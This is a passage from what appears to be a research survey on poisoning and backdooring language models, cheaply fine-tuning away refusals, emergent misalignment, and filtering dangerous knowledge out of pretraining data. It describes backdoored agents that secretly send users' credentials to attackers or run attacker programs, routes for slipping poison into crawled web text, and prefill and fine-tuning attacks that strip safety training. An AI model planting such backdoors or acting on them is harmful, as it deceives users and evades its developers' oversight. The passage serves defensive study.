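The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to p, whatever the target. The formula is better for showing this trend than for predicting a count, because its constants are rounded and, as Souly and colleagues warn, other formulas could fit the same data. Their fitted formula for pretraining did not depend on dataset size at all.

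Tan and colleagues, at the company hydrox.ai, found that about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 were enough to plant a behaviour in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Each poisoned example paired the trigger with a single word of agreement and contained no harmful answer, but the Llama models often went on to supply the harmful content themselves. GPT-3.5 tended to agree and then stop, so the same poison can have a serious effect on one model and almost none on another.

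A third test involved an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 4 billion weights to do its work correctly and, after a certain date, to also send the user's credentials to an attacker without mentioning it. Across 161 training runs with different amounts of clean and poisoned data, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. The backdoor became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

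The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data here too, though this is a weaker test than the one by Souly and colleagues because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold was also not sharp. Four runs with the same numbers of examples and almost identical training error ended with success rates between 23 and 99.7 per cent, depending only on the random starting conditions.

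### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

Larger models train on more clean text, which might weaken the poison, but they also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that these two effects may roughly cancel. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed nearly constant when they varied the amount of clean data for a model of fixed size.

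*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found in fine-tuning experiments that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from the output of another model built on the same base. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

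They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose a is the share of the German trait that the model ties to the task of continuing number lists, and b is the share it ties to the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so these examples show only that a + b = 1. Training on these examples alone tends to link the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the task without the name or the trait, so they show that a = 0. Then b must be 1, and the name becomes the trigger.

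Clean data had a similar role in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. A poisoner who wants the backdoor to stay hidden therefore needs clean data, and a pretraining corpus supplies plenty. However, Clarke and colleagues found the strengthening effect only with clean data that closely matched the poison, and most pretraining text looks nothing like it. Most of the clean text in pretraining therefore probably has little effect on the backdoor.

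In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a mathematical model small enough to solve exactly. They calculate how strong a trigger must be, meaning how far it must shift the input, when a fraction π of one class of the training data is poisoned. If the network can only reweight features it already has, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the network can learn new features, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). The same cut then requires a trigger about three times as strong.

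This helps to explain why dilution is such a weak defence, but it does not predict that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. If the amount of poison is fixed and the clean data grows 20-fold, the second rule still requires a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The theory also describes a single artificial neuron, though experiments on small image classifiers support it. Its network stays the same size as the data grows, while Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more data.

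The percentage of poisoned data is still the natural measure when a poisoner wants to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A few hundred documents in a large corpus would do negligible damage of this kind, and Souly and colleagues found no meaningful drop in their backdoored Pythia model's scores on standard tests.

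### More complicated triggers and behaviours

Models easily learn to produce gibberish or switch languages. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) varied the difficulty of the trigger by requiring between one and ten strings to appear together. The number of fine-tuning examples needed to plant the behaviour grew with the number of strings.

Some triggers proved impossible to plant this way. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a secret arithmetic rule applied to 16 numbers. When the rule depended on only one of the numbers, 10,000 triggered examples taught four models to recognise new cases with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy. But when it depended on all 16, the models memorised most of their training examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Kaneko argues on theoretical grounds that a model must learn the trigger's rule for labelled examples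 to plant a backdoor, so poisoning cannot work if the model is unable to learn the rule through training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the most demanding behaviour anyone has planted through pretraining data alone. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned each into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose. In the main experiments the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents.

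They also tried using fewer poisoned documents with the largest model and a rare string as the trigger. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted a success if the malicious command appeared at least once. With 500,000 documents, the success rate was 20 per cent in the run they used for comparison. With 2,500, it was 1.4 per cent, compared with zero when the trigger was absent. The 1.4 per cent figure is unreliable because it came from a single run, and an intermediate number of documents gave an even lower rate. Even so, 2,500 documents only just produced this behaviour, although that is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish.

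| Planted behaviour | Stage of training | Poisoned items | Size of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 failed, 250 worked | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| One word of agreement (Tan and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
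| Hidden extra command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |
| Running an attacker's program (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 2,500 gave 1.4 per cent success, 500,000 gave 20 per cent | 100 billion tokens |

The counts suggest that complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents, but other differences between the experiments could explain some of the gap. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the trigger worked at least 90 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after extensive post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs during pretraining.

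Planting a behaviour could take a large number of poisoned documents, but the same number whatever the size of the corpus. If so, 500,000 documents would be 0.1 per cent of the data Hu and colleagues used but a much smaller share of a leading developer's. Their experiments cannot show whether this is the case, because all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Testing it would mean keeping the poisoned documents fixed and varying the amount of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish.

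Even this backdoor only had to reproduce a memorised command. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning could plant a behaviour that has to adapt to its context, such as making a coding assistant insert a different subtle flaw into each program it edits.

### Whether a backdoor survives post-training

A backdoor planted in pretraining must survive the developer's later changes to the model, and the evidence on whether it can is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived post-training, while those that made it answer harmful requests mostly did not.

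Souly and colleagues simulated post-training by teaching their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. Fifty to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. These examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, much as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests trains against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. But other hidden behaviours may never come up in post-training.

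The agents trained by Hu and colleagues are one such case. Their second trigger was ordinary text, a file path containing a particular company's name, and the backdoor it activated survived all three stages of post-training. In the 4-billion-weight model, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers, 91.3 per cent after training on preferences between answers, and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the last figure would imply a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt. If some tasks are easier for the attacker than others, the average rate per attempt is higher.

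The trigger rarely worked before post-training, because the base model had not yet learned the format agents use to issue commands. A developer who tested the base model would probably have missed the planted behaviour.

The backdoor worked more often in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate was 13.1 per cent in the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rarely used association better through later training.

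Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. After post-training, their smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the preference the poison gave it, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. This is possibly because the preference had no trigger and could influence any answer about the companies, so general question-answering training may have weakened it. The file-path backdoor was dormant unless its trigger appeared, so clean post-training gave the model little occasion to unlearn it. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in their models, data and measurements.

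### Getting documents into the training data

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the dataset. A real poisoner depends on a web crawler copying the right pages and the developer's filters keeping them. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted in website comment sections is to get through both steps. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites.

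The researchers found comments on 3.4 per cent of nearly 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. When they replaced these comments with their own text, 71.9 per cent of the replacements survived conversion to plain text. Of the pages then filtered for format, language and quality, 5.5 per cent passed every filter. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 0.13 per cent chance of success on a randomly chosen page, so an attacker would need to try around 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents.

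Most of those attempts would be on pages without comments. On pages with comments, the chance is about 4 per cent, and about 6,300 comments would be enough. This assumes that every such page accepts the comments, although many sites require an account or block automated posts.

But 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching the total number of poisoned tokens would take about 8,400 comments in the final dataset. Souly and colleagues did not test whether short passages work as well as long ones.

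The kind of text matters too. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed the signal from gibberish poison but left about two-thirds of the false claims written in normal prose. Hu and colleagues found that documents describing the planted behaviour in ordinary prose worked better than ones that imitated a conversation with an agent. The prose documents are also harder to filter out. Gibberish poison, for which the number of documents needed is best established, may therefore be among the easiest to keep out of a corpus.

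All these odds come from one open set of filters and one public archive. Companies rarely publish which pages they collect or how they select them, so a poisoner cannot know in advance whether enough documents will get through. The poisoner can place more documents to compensate, but this risks someone noticing.

### Models beyond 13 billion weights

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at the scale of today's leading models. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text. GLM-5 was trained on about 110 times as many tokens, whereas the amount of text in Souly and colleagues' main runs increased only about 22-fold. The number needed could rise slowly enough to look constant over that range and still be noticeably higher for GLM-5. It could also fall,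 if larger models learn enough more from each document to outweigh the extra clean text.

Many developers now end pretraining with a stage that concentrates on selected, high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how this stage would affect a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, but that text came from the same general corpus as the earlier training data, and the poisoned documents had come shortly before it.

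## Why so little training changes behaviour

Developers trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, yet 51 examples were enough to undo its refusals. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Post-training may only select among behaviours the model already has. Safety training may change little beyond the opening words of an answer. A useful change may involve very few adjustable numbers. Models may also tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. All four can be partly true, but none explains all the evidence.

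### Selecting among existing behaviours

A base model is trained on recipes, forum arguments, textbooks and propaganda, and it can continue a text in any of these styles. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from this training, and post-training only teaches it which style to use with people. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested it by fine-tuning a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Ten passes through that much text take about 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours on one chip at 400 trillion operations per second.

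Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They preferred its answer to GPT-4's, or rated the two equal, 43 per cent of the time. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed a request being declined, but the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse on the ten with malicious intent, responding safely to six. Zhou and colleagues give no score for a model trained without the 13 refusals, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed.

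According to the hypothesis, post-training teaches style, which preference ratings reward. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) measured correct answers instead. Training on 1,000 mathematics problems improved a model's mathematics far more than training on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples did, and the same was true of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on whether the problems taught the model new skills or drew out ones it already had, and the hypothesis is worded too loosely to settle that.

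Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the loose wording with a quantity measured in bits. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

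According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the shortest possible length. Each program contained a prompt, an adapter or a set of training examples. The researchers compressed the examples using the model itself, so text that the model already predicted well took up very little space.

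A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of Olmo3-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The program is about 545 bytes, the size of 90 words of plain text. Without such a program, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6 per cent. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent, and longer ones scored only slightly higher.

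Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test any safety behaviour, but the refusal direction allows a rough comparison. In Llama 3 70B, this direction is a list of 8,192 numbers, which takes up about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Someone who has the list knows nearly everything needed to remove most of the model's refusals.

The measure doesn't include the time needed to find a program, which can be long even when the program is short. The result explains how a small dataset can hold enough information to change a model, but not why the training is so quick. It also suggests that "superficial" understates the effect of post-training. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while for the finished assistant anything beyond 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The developers had included similar problems in post-training, which may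 partly explain this gap. A tamperer who starts from a finished assistant benefits from that work without having to repeat it.

### The opening words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trace the weakness of safety training to the first few words of a model's answer. When they put 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 96 per cent of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 per cent.

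The reverse also worked. The chat model almost never gave a harmful answer unaided, but it continued one 42 per cent of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens, and 57 per cent of the time when they supplied 40. A token-by-token comparison showed that the chat model's predictions differed from the base model's mainly at the start of an answer.

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only how likely the model is to begin it. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose both are 0.9 for some harmful answer. If safety training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.81 to 0.0009, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. The usual training doesn't lower the second probability, because people who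 write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the later text that would be penalised.

The shortcut is also quick to reverse. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token, so a token at 0.001 incurs a penalty of 6.9 and a token at 0.9 a penalty of 0.1. The first corrections therefore fall mostly on the opening words of an answer, where the safety training is concentrated. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 after two weight updates, 76.4 after four and 87.9 after six. Six updates use a few hundred examples, counting repeats, and at 500 tokens each, one chip can process them in less than a minute.

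This may also be why harmless data weakens refusals. Chat models learn to open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while many datasets go straight to the answer. Training on these datasets therefore makes large corrections to the opening words, which could disturb the refusals too. After training on summaries of conversations, the chat model gave harmful answers 23.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers made the first corrections smaller, the figure was 3.8 per cent. This did not protect the model against training on harmful examples.

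Shallow training partly explains why so little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. Qi and colleagues gave the chat model deeper training on 256 harmful requests, with answers that often began harmfully and turned into a refusal up to 100 tokens in. When they then started the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens, it gave a harmful answer only 4.5 per cent of the time. But fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised harmful answers to 55.2 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent for the original model. The researchers could only add the deeper training to a finished model, and including it from the start might have worked better.

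The explanation also doesn't fit perfectly with abliteration, because the refusal direction is already present while the model reads the request, before it writes anything. Perhaps the direction triggers the refusing words, and the two findings describe different stages of one process. Llama 2 is also an old model, and although *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the safety training of current models shallow, it cites the 2024 study for this. Recent models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so their opening words are now part of the reasoning. This doesn't necessarily remove the weakness, since GLM-5.3 usually complied when researchers wrote the start of its reasoning.

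### A few adjustable numbers

Fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights, but most tasks don't require adjusting each one independently. Consider a toy model with three weights, each starting at 1, which does its task correctly whenever the weights add up to 6. We can train it by adjusting a single number, t, adding t to the first weight and 2t to the second. The sum is then 3 + 3t, which reaches 6 when t = 1 and the weights are 2, 3 and 1. Almost any other multiples of t would also work, because the task places only one condition on the weights. If the first weight also had to equal 5, adjusting one number would nearly always fail and two would be needed.

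The number of dials a task needs is called its intrinsic dimension. In a real model, each dial moves all the weights at once in a fixed random pattern:

new weights = original weights + P × dials

Fine-tuning can be limited to a small set of adjustable numbers, each of which scales a fixed, random pattern of changes to the model's weights. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) looked for the fewest adjustable numbers that gave 90 per cent of the score from adjusting every weight. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed 207 to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896. When the researchers pretrained a copy of the smaller model themselves, the number it needed for six tasks fell as pretraining went on.

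This helps to explain why a few hundred examples can be enough. They can determine the settings of 200 dials, though they could never determine hundreds of millions of weights separately. However, the 90 per cent target was fairly lenient, because always giving the more common answer on a yes-or-no task already scores at least 50 per cent.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took the idea much further with a modern assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By training 13 numbers, which fill 26 bytes, they raised its score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. Elsewhere the paper lists a starting score of 88.2 per cent, which would make the gain much smaller. Its results on a wider set of six mathematics tests are more convincing:

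| Numbers trained | Average score on six tests (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 55.2 |

Training only thirteen numbers produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full training. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best scores. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model could already do the mathematics and only had to change its style, such as by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

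These results came from reinforcement learning. Training on worked examples, which is how most people remove refusals, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Even at 1,000 times the size, an update of 13 numbers becomes only 13,000 numbers. However, the experiments covered only mathematics, and neither study measured refusals.

Training fewer parameters saves little computation, as with ordinary adapters. The model still had to make 90,000 attempts at the GSM8K problems. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't explain why refusals in particular would be easy to remove, since it is low for paraphrases and arithmetic too.

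### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that some changes take less training than others because models are elastic, like a stretched spring. Post-training pulls the model away from its pretrained behaviour, and further training of almost any kind lets it move back.

They connect this to the sizes of the datasets. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they measure how well a model has learned a dataset by how far it can compress it. They then consider a model trained on a large dataset, a smaller one and a tiny third one, which stand for pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the other two worsens, in inverse proportion to their sizes:

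pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ post-training data × loss of fit to it

Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on more than 10 million annotated examples. At 500 tokens each, 10 million examples would come to 5 billion tokens, or 1/3,000 of the pretraining text. If the rule held exactly, further training would worsen the model's fit to those examples about 3,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

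However, the proof treats all the data as one pool, and adding 51 examples to a pool of 10 million could hardly change anything. Fine-tuning has a large effect because it comes last, when each adjustment to the model is based only on the new examples. The rule may explain why a model loses its post-training before its general knowledge, but not why so few examples are enough. Ji and colleagues also assume that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which they list as the theory's main limitation.

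Their experiments are better evidence. They trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models given the largest number of desirable examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower than the others'. Among three models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, the first drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in copies of a small model that had more pretraining, though the range was narrow, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens.

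Elasticity does not seem to be the main reason so little training changes behaviour, because many changes that lead away from pretrained behaviour also take little training. Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a usable assistant with 1,000 examples, and Qi and colleagues taught a model to break off a harmful answer with 256. Data poisoning has made models respond to a trigger with gibberish or a sudden switch to German, using a few hundred documents or fewer, although no ordinary pretraining text links those responses to the trigger.

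Removing refusals can also push a model past its pretrained behaviour. Six adjustments took the Llama 2 chat model to 87.9 per cent harmful answers, compared with 68.6 per cent for the base model. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the base model may have scored lower partly because it drifted off topic, but a chat model that was only returning to its pretrained behaviour would have drifted too. Elasticity may somewhat reduce the compute needed to return a model to its pretrained behaviour, but training it away from that behaviour already takes little compute.

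### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour in almost every context, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how they trained models to write computer code with security flaws, after which the models behaved in toxic and harmful ways on ordinary prompts unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code that was presented as teaching material, which gave an innocent reason for the flaws, so the models must have learned more than a coding habit.

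*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that scores for deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that four models became less aligned, including one with 397 billion weights. The datasets need not be large or contain code. According to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers commonly use a dataset of 1,247 examples of harmful medical advice.

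The effect is less dependable than these results suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an earlier study that did not find it in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Rates of misalignment are also hard to compare between studies. Most studies have another model grade the answers to a few open-ended questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results shift with the questions, the grader and the cut-off scores. Models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

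This evidence best fits the view that fine-tuning selects among behaviours the model already has. To give bad advice only about medicine, a model needs a rule that limits the bad advice to medicine, while a generally malicious character gives bad medical advice without one. Pretraining text contains many such characters, so bringing one out may be easier than building the rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some support, finding that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

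Elasticity suggests instead that narrow training simply wears away the post-training and exposes the base model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* mentions a supporting finding that the activations of misaligned models come to resemble those of the base model. But this can't explain a result in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), whose abstract Bruce Schneier's blog reprinted in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). A model trained to give outdated names for bird species went on to behave as though it were living in the 19th century, which a base model has no general tendency to do. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

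In another of their experiments, training a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a fondness for Wagner, led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler, though no single detail was enough to identify him. If a model could imitate a million characters, picking out one would take only about 20 bits of information, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Twenty clues would be enough if each ruled out half the remaining candidates. The model had already learned how Hitler talked and what he wanted, so the training data only had to select his persona.

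The same paper describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator, although no training example had shown them. Selection explains such results well after the fact, but nobody could have used it to list them in advance.

Reversing emergent misalignment also seems to take little training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when they came from a different subject. Rao and colleagues doubt that recovery is so quick, because most of the apparent speed disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Recovery may also be incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a misaligned GPT-4o seemed almost cured after training on 10,000 examples of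 good behaviour, but it still gave misaligned answers to two of eight questions when its standing instructions were about coding. The training had evidently led the model to select a better behaviour in most situations without removing the bad one.

### Larger models and deeper safety training

Selection, intrinsic dimension and elasticity all imply that the number of examples needed stays low as models grow. A larger model can produce more behaviours, but doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit to the information needed to pick one. Aghajanyan and Morris both found that intrinsic dimension fell with model size, and Ji found that larger models reverted faster. The 51 examples that worked on models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights fit this pattern. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found much the same relation between how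 strongly a model learns a narrow behaviour and how far the behaviour spreads across the sizes and families they tested.

Fine-tuning on a fixed number of examples takes a smaller fraction of pretraining compute as models grow, because developers usually pretrain larger models on more text. How shallow safety training is depends on what the developer trains the model to do after the first few words of a response, not directly on the model's size.

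It is also the only one of the four explanations that clearly predicts that deeper safety training takes more compute to undo, and the fall from 88.9 to 55.2 per cent in Qi's experiment partly supports this. If post-training only selects among existing behaviours, training on extra refusals strengthens the selection but leaves the alternative in the weights. Intrinsic dimension gives no clear prediction, because nobody has measured whether deeper training increases the number of adjustable parameters needed to undo it.

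The work on elasticity leaves it unclear whether more safety data protects a model from tampering. By the rule about dataset sizes, ten times as much safety data should make the safety training ten times as hard to dislodge, yet in Ji's experiments the models with more safety data lost their safe behaviour faster. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* similarly found that models that began better aligned lost more of that alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. The paper cautions that those models may simply have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

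## Why knowledge and skill cost more to add than behaviour

Removing refusals takes little compute when the model has already learned the subject. If the subject never appeared in the training text, teaching it takes more data and compute, and how much more depends on what is missing. A fact has to come from some document, while a skill such as finding flaws in software can come from general abilities that the developer wanted to keep.

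### Removing a subject from the pretraining text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text. For the others, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The filter has two stages. The first searches each pretraining document for key terms, using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the second stage, a small text classifier checks the remaining documents and keeps the harmless ones. The pipeline takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

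The researchers relied mostly on the list. They used the classifier for only one version of the filtered data, and only in the final stage, which was 50 billion tokens of selected text. Everywhere else they dropped every document the list caught, which was 8.42 per cent of the main pretraining set. They preferred losing some harmless biology to letting dangerous text through.

The standard four-option test of this knowledge can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, when random guessing should score 25. The researchers therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects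 did not noticeably fall.

### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the same kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects.

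Another experiment shows why. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the dangerous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models showed no more knowledge of it than before. The articles could not have taught the models facts about the biology, so the models with circuit breaking must already have contained them, and the fine-tuning only had to disrupt whatever was suppressing them.

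The amount of text is large compared with what it takes to remove refusals:

| Change | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of the model's pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with 51 examples (Dombrowski and colleagues) | About 255,000 (estimate) | One part in 60 million |
| Removing refusals from Llama 3 70B (Volkov) | About 2.6 million (estimate) | One part in 6 million |
| Restoring filtered biology, with the model still resisting (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million | One part in 1,800 |

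The last share looks high partly because these models had little pretraining. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same 305 million tokens would be one part in 49,000. Even for O'Brien's models, the share is only 0.055 per cent. Their resistance is strong compared with other defences, but a result at this scale gives little indication of what would happen if an attacker used 1 per cent of the pretraining compute.

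The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, but they expect the data to be harder to get. Their documents and accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars for data and a good deal of expert time. The documents were fairly harmless stand-ins, and text that taught someone to make a weapon would probably be harder to obtain.

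The researchers tested only some methods of attack, and a better one might need less text. The models were weak for their size, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the standard test. They never trained the models as assistants, and they measured only short factual answers.

They also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones by adding rewritten documents full of errors to the final stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts later but often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

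### Why filtering suits facts better than behaviour

Filtering has worked less well against unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. The proposed explanation is that a specialised fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise information. A model that has never read an insult can still learn to be unpleasant from a few examples, because it already has the vocabulary.

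Some facts also appear in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, picked up basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents, some of which quoted a French sentence or two. A filter that judges whole documents must either let such passages through or discard a lot of useful text with them.

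Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, the model could still see the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them. The largest models scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

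They measured the effect by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train it. When whole documents were filtered instead, it was only about 1/30. If the largest model trained on 20 tokens per weight, its pretraining took about 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and the version with blanked-out tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained for about two minutes on one fast chip.

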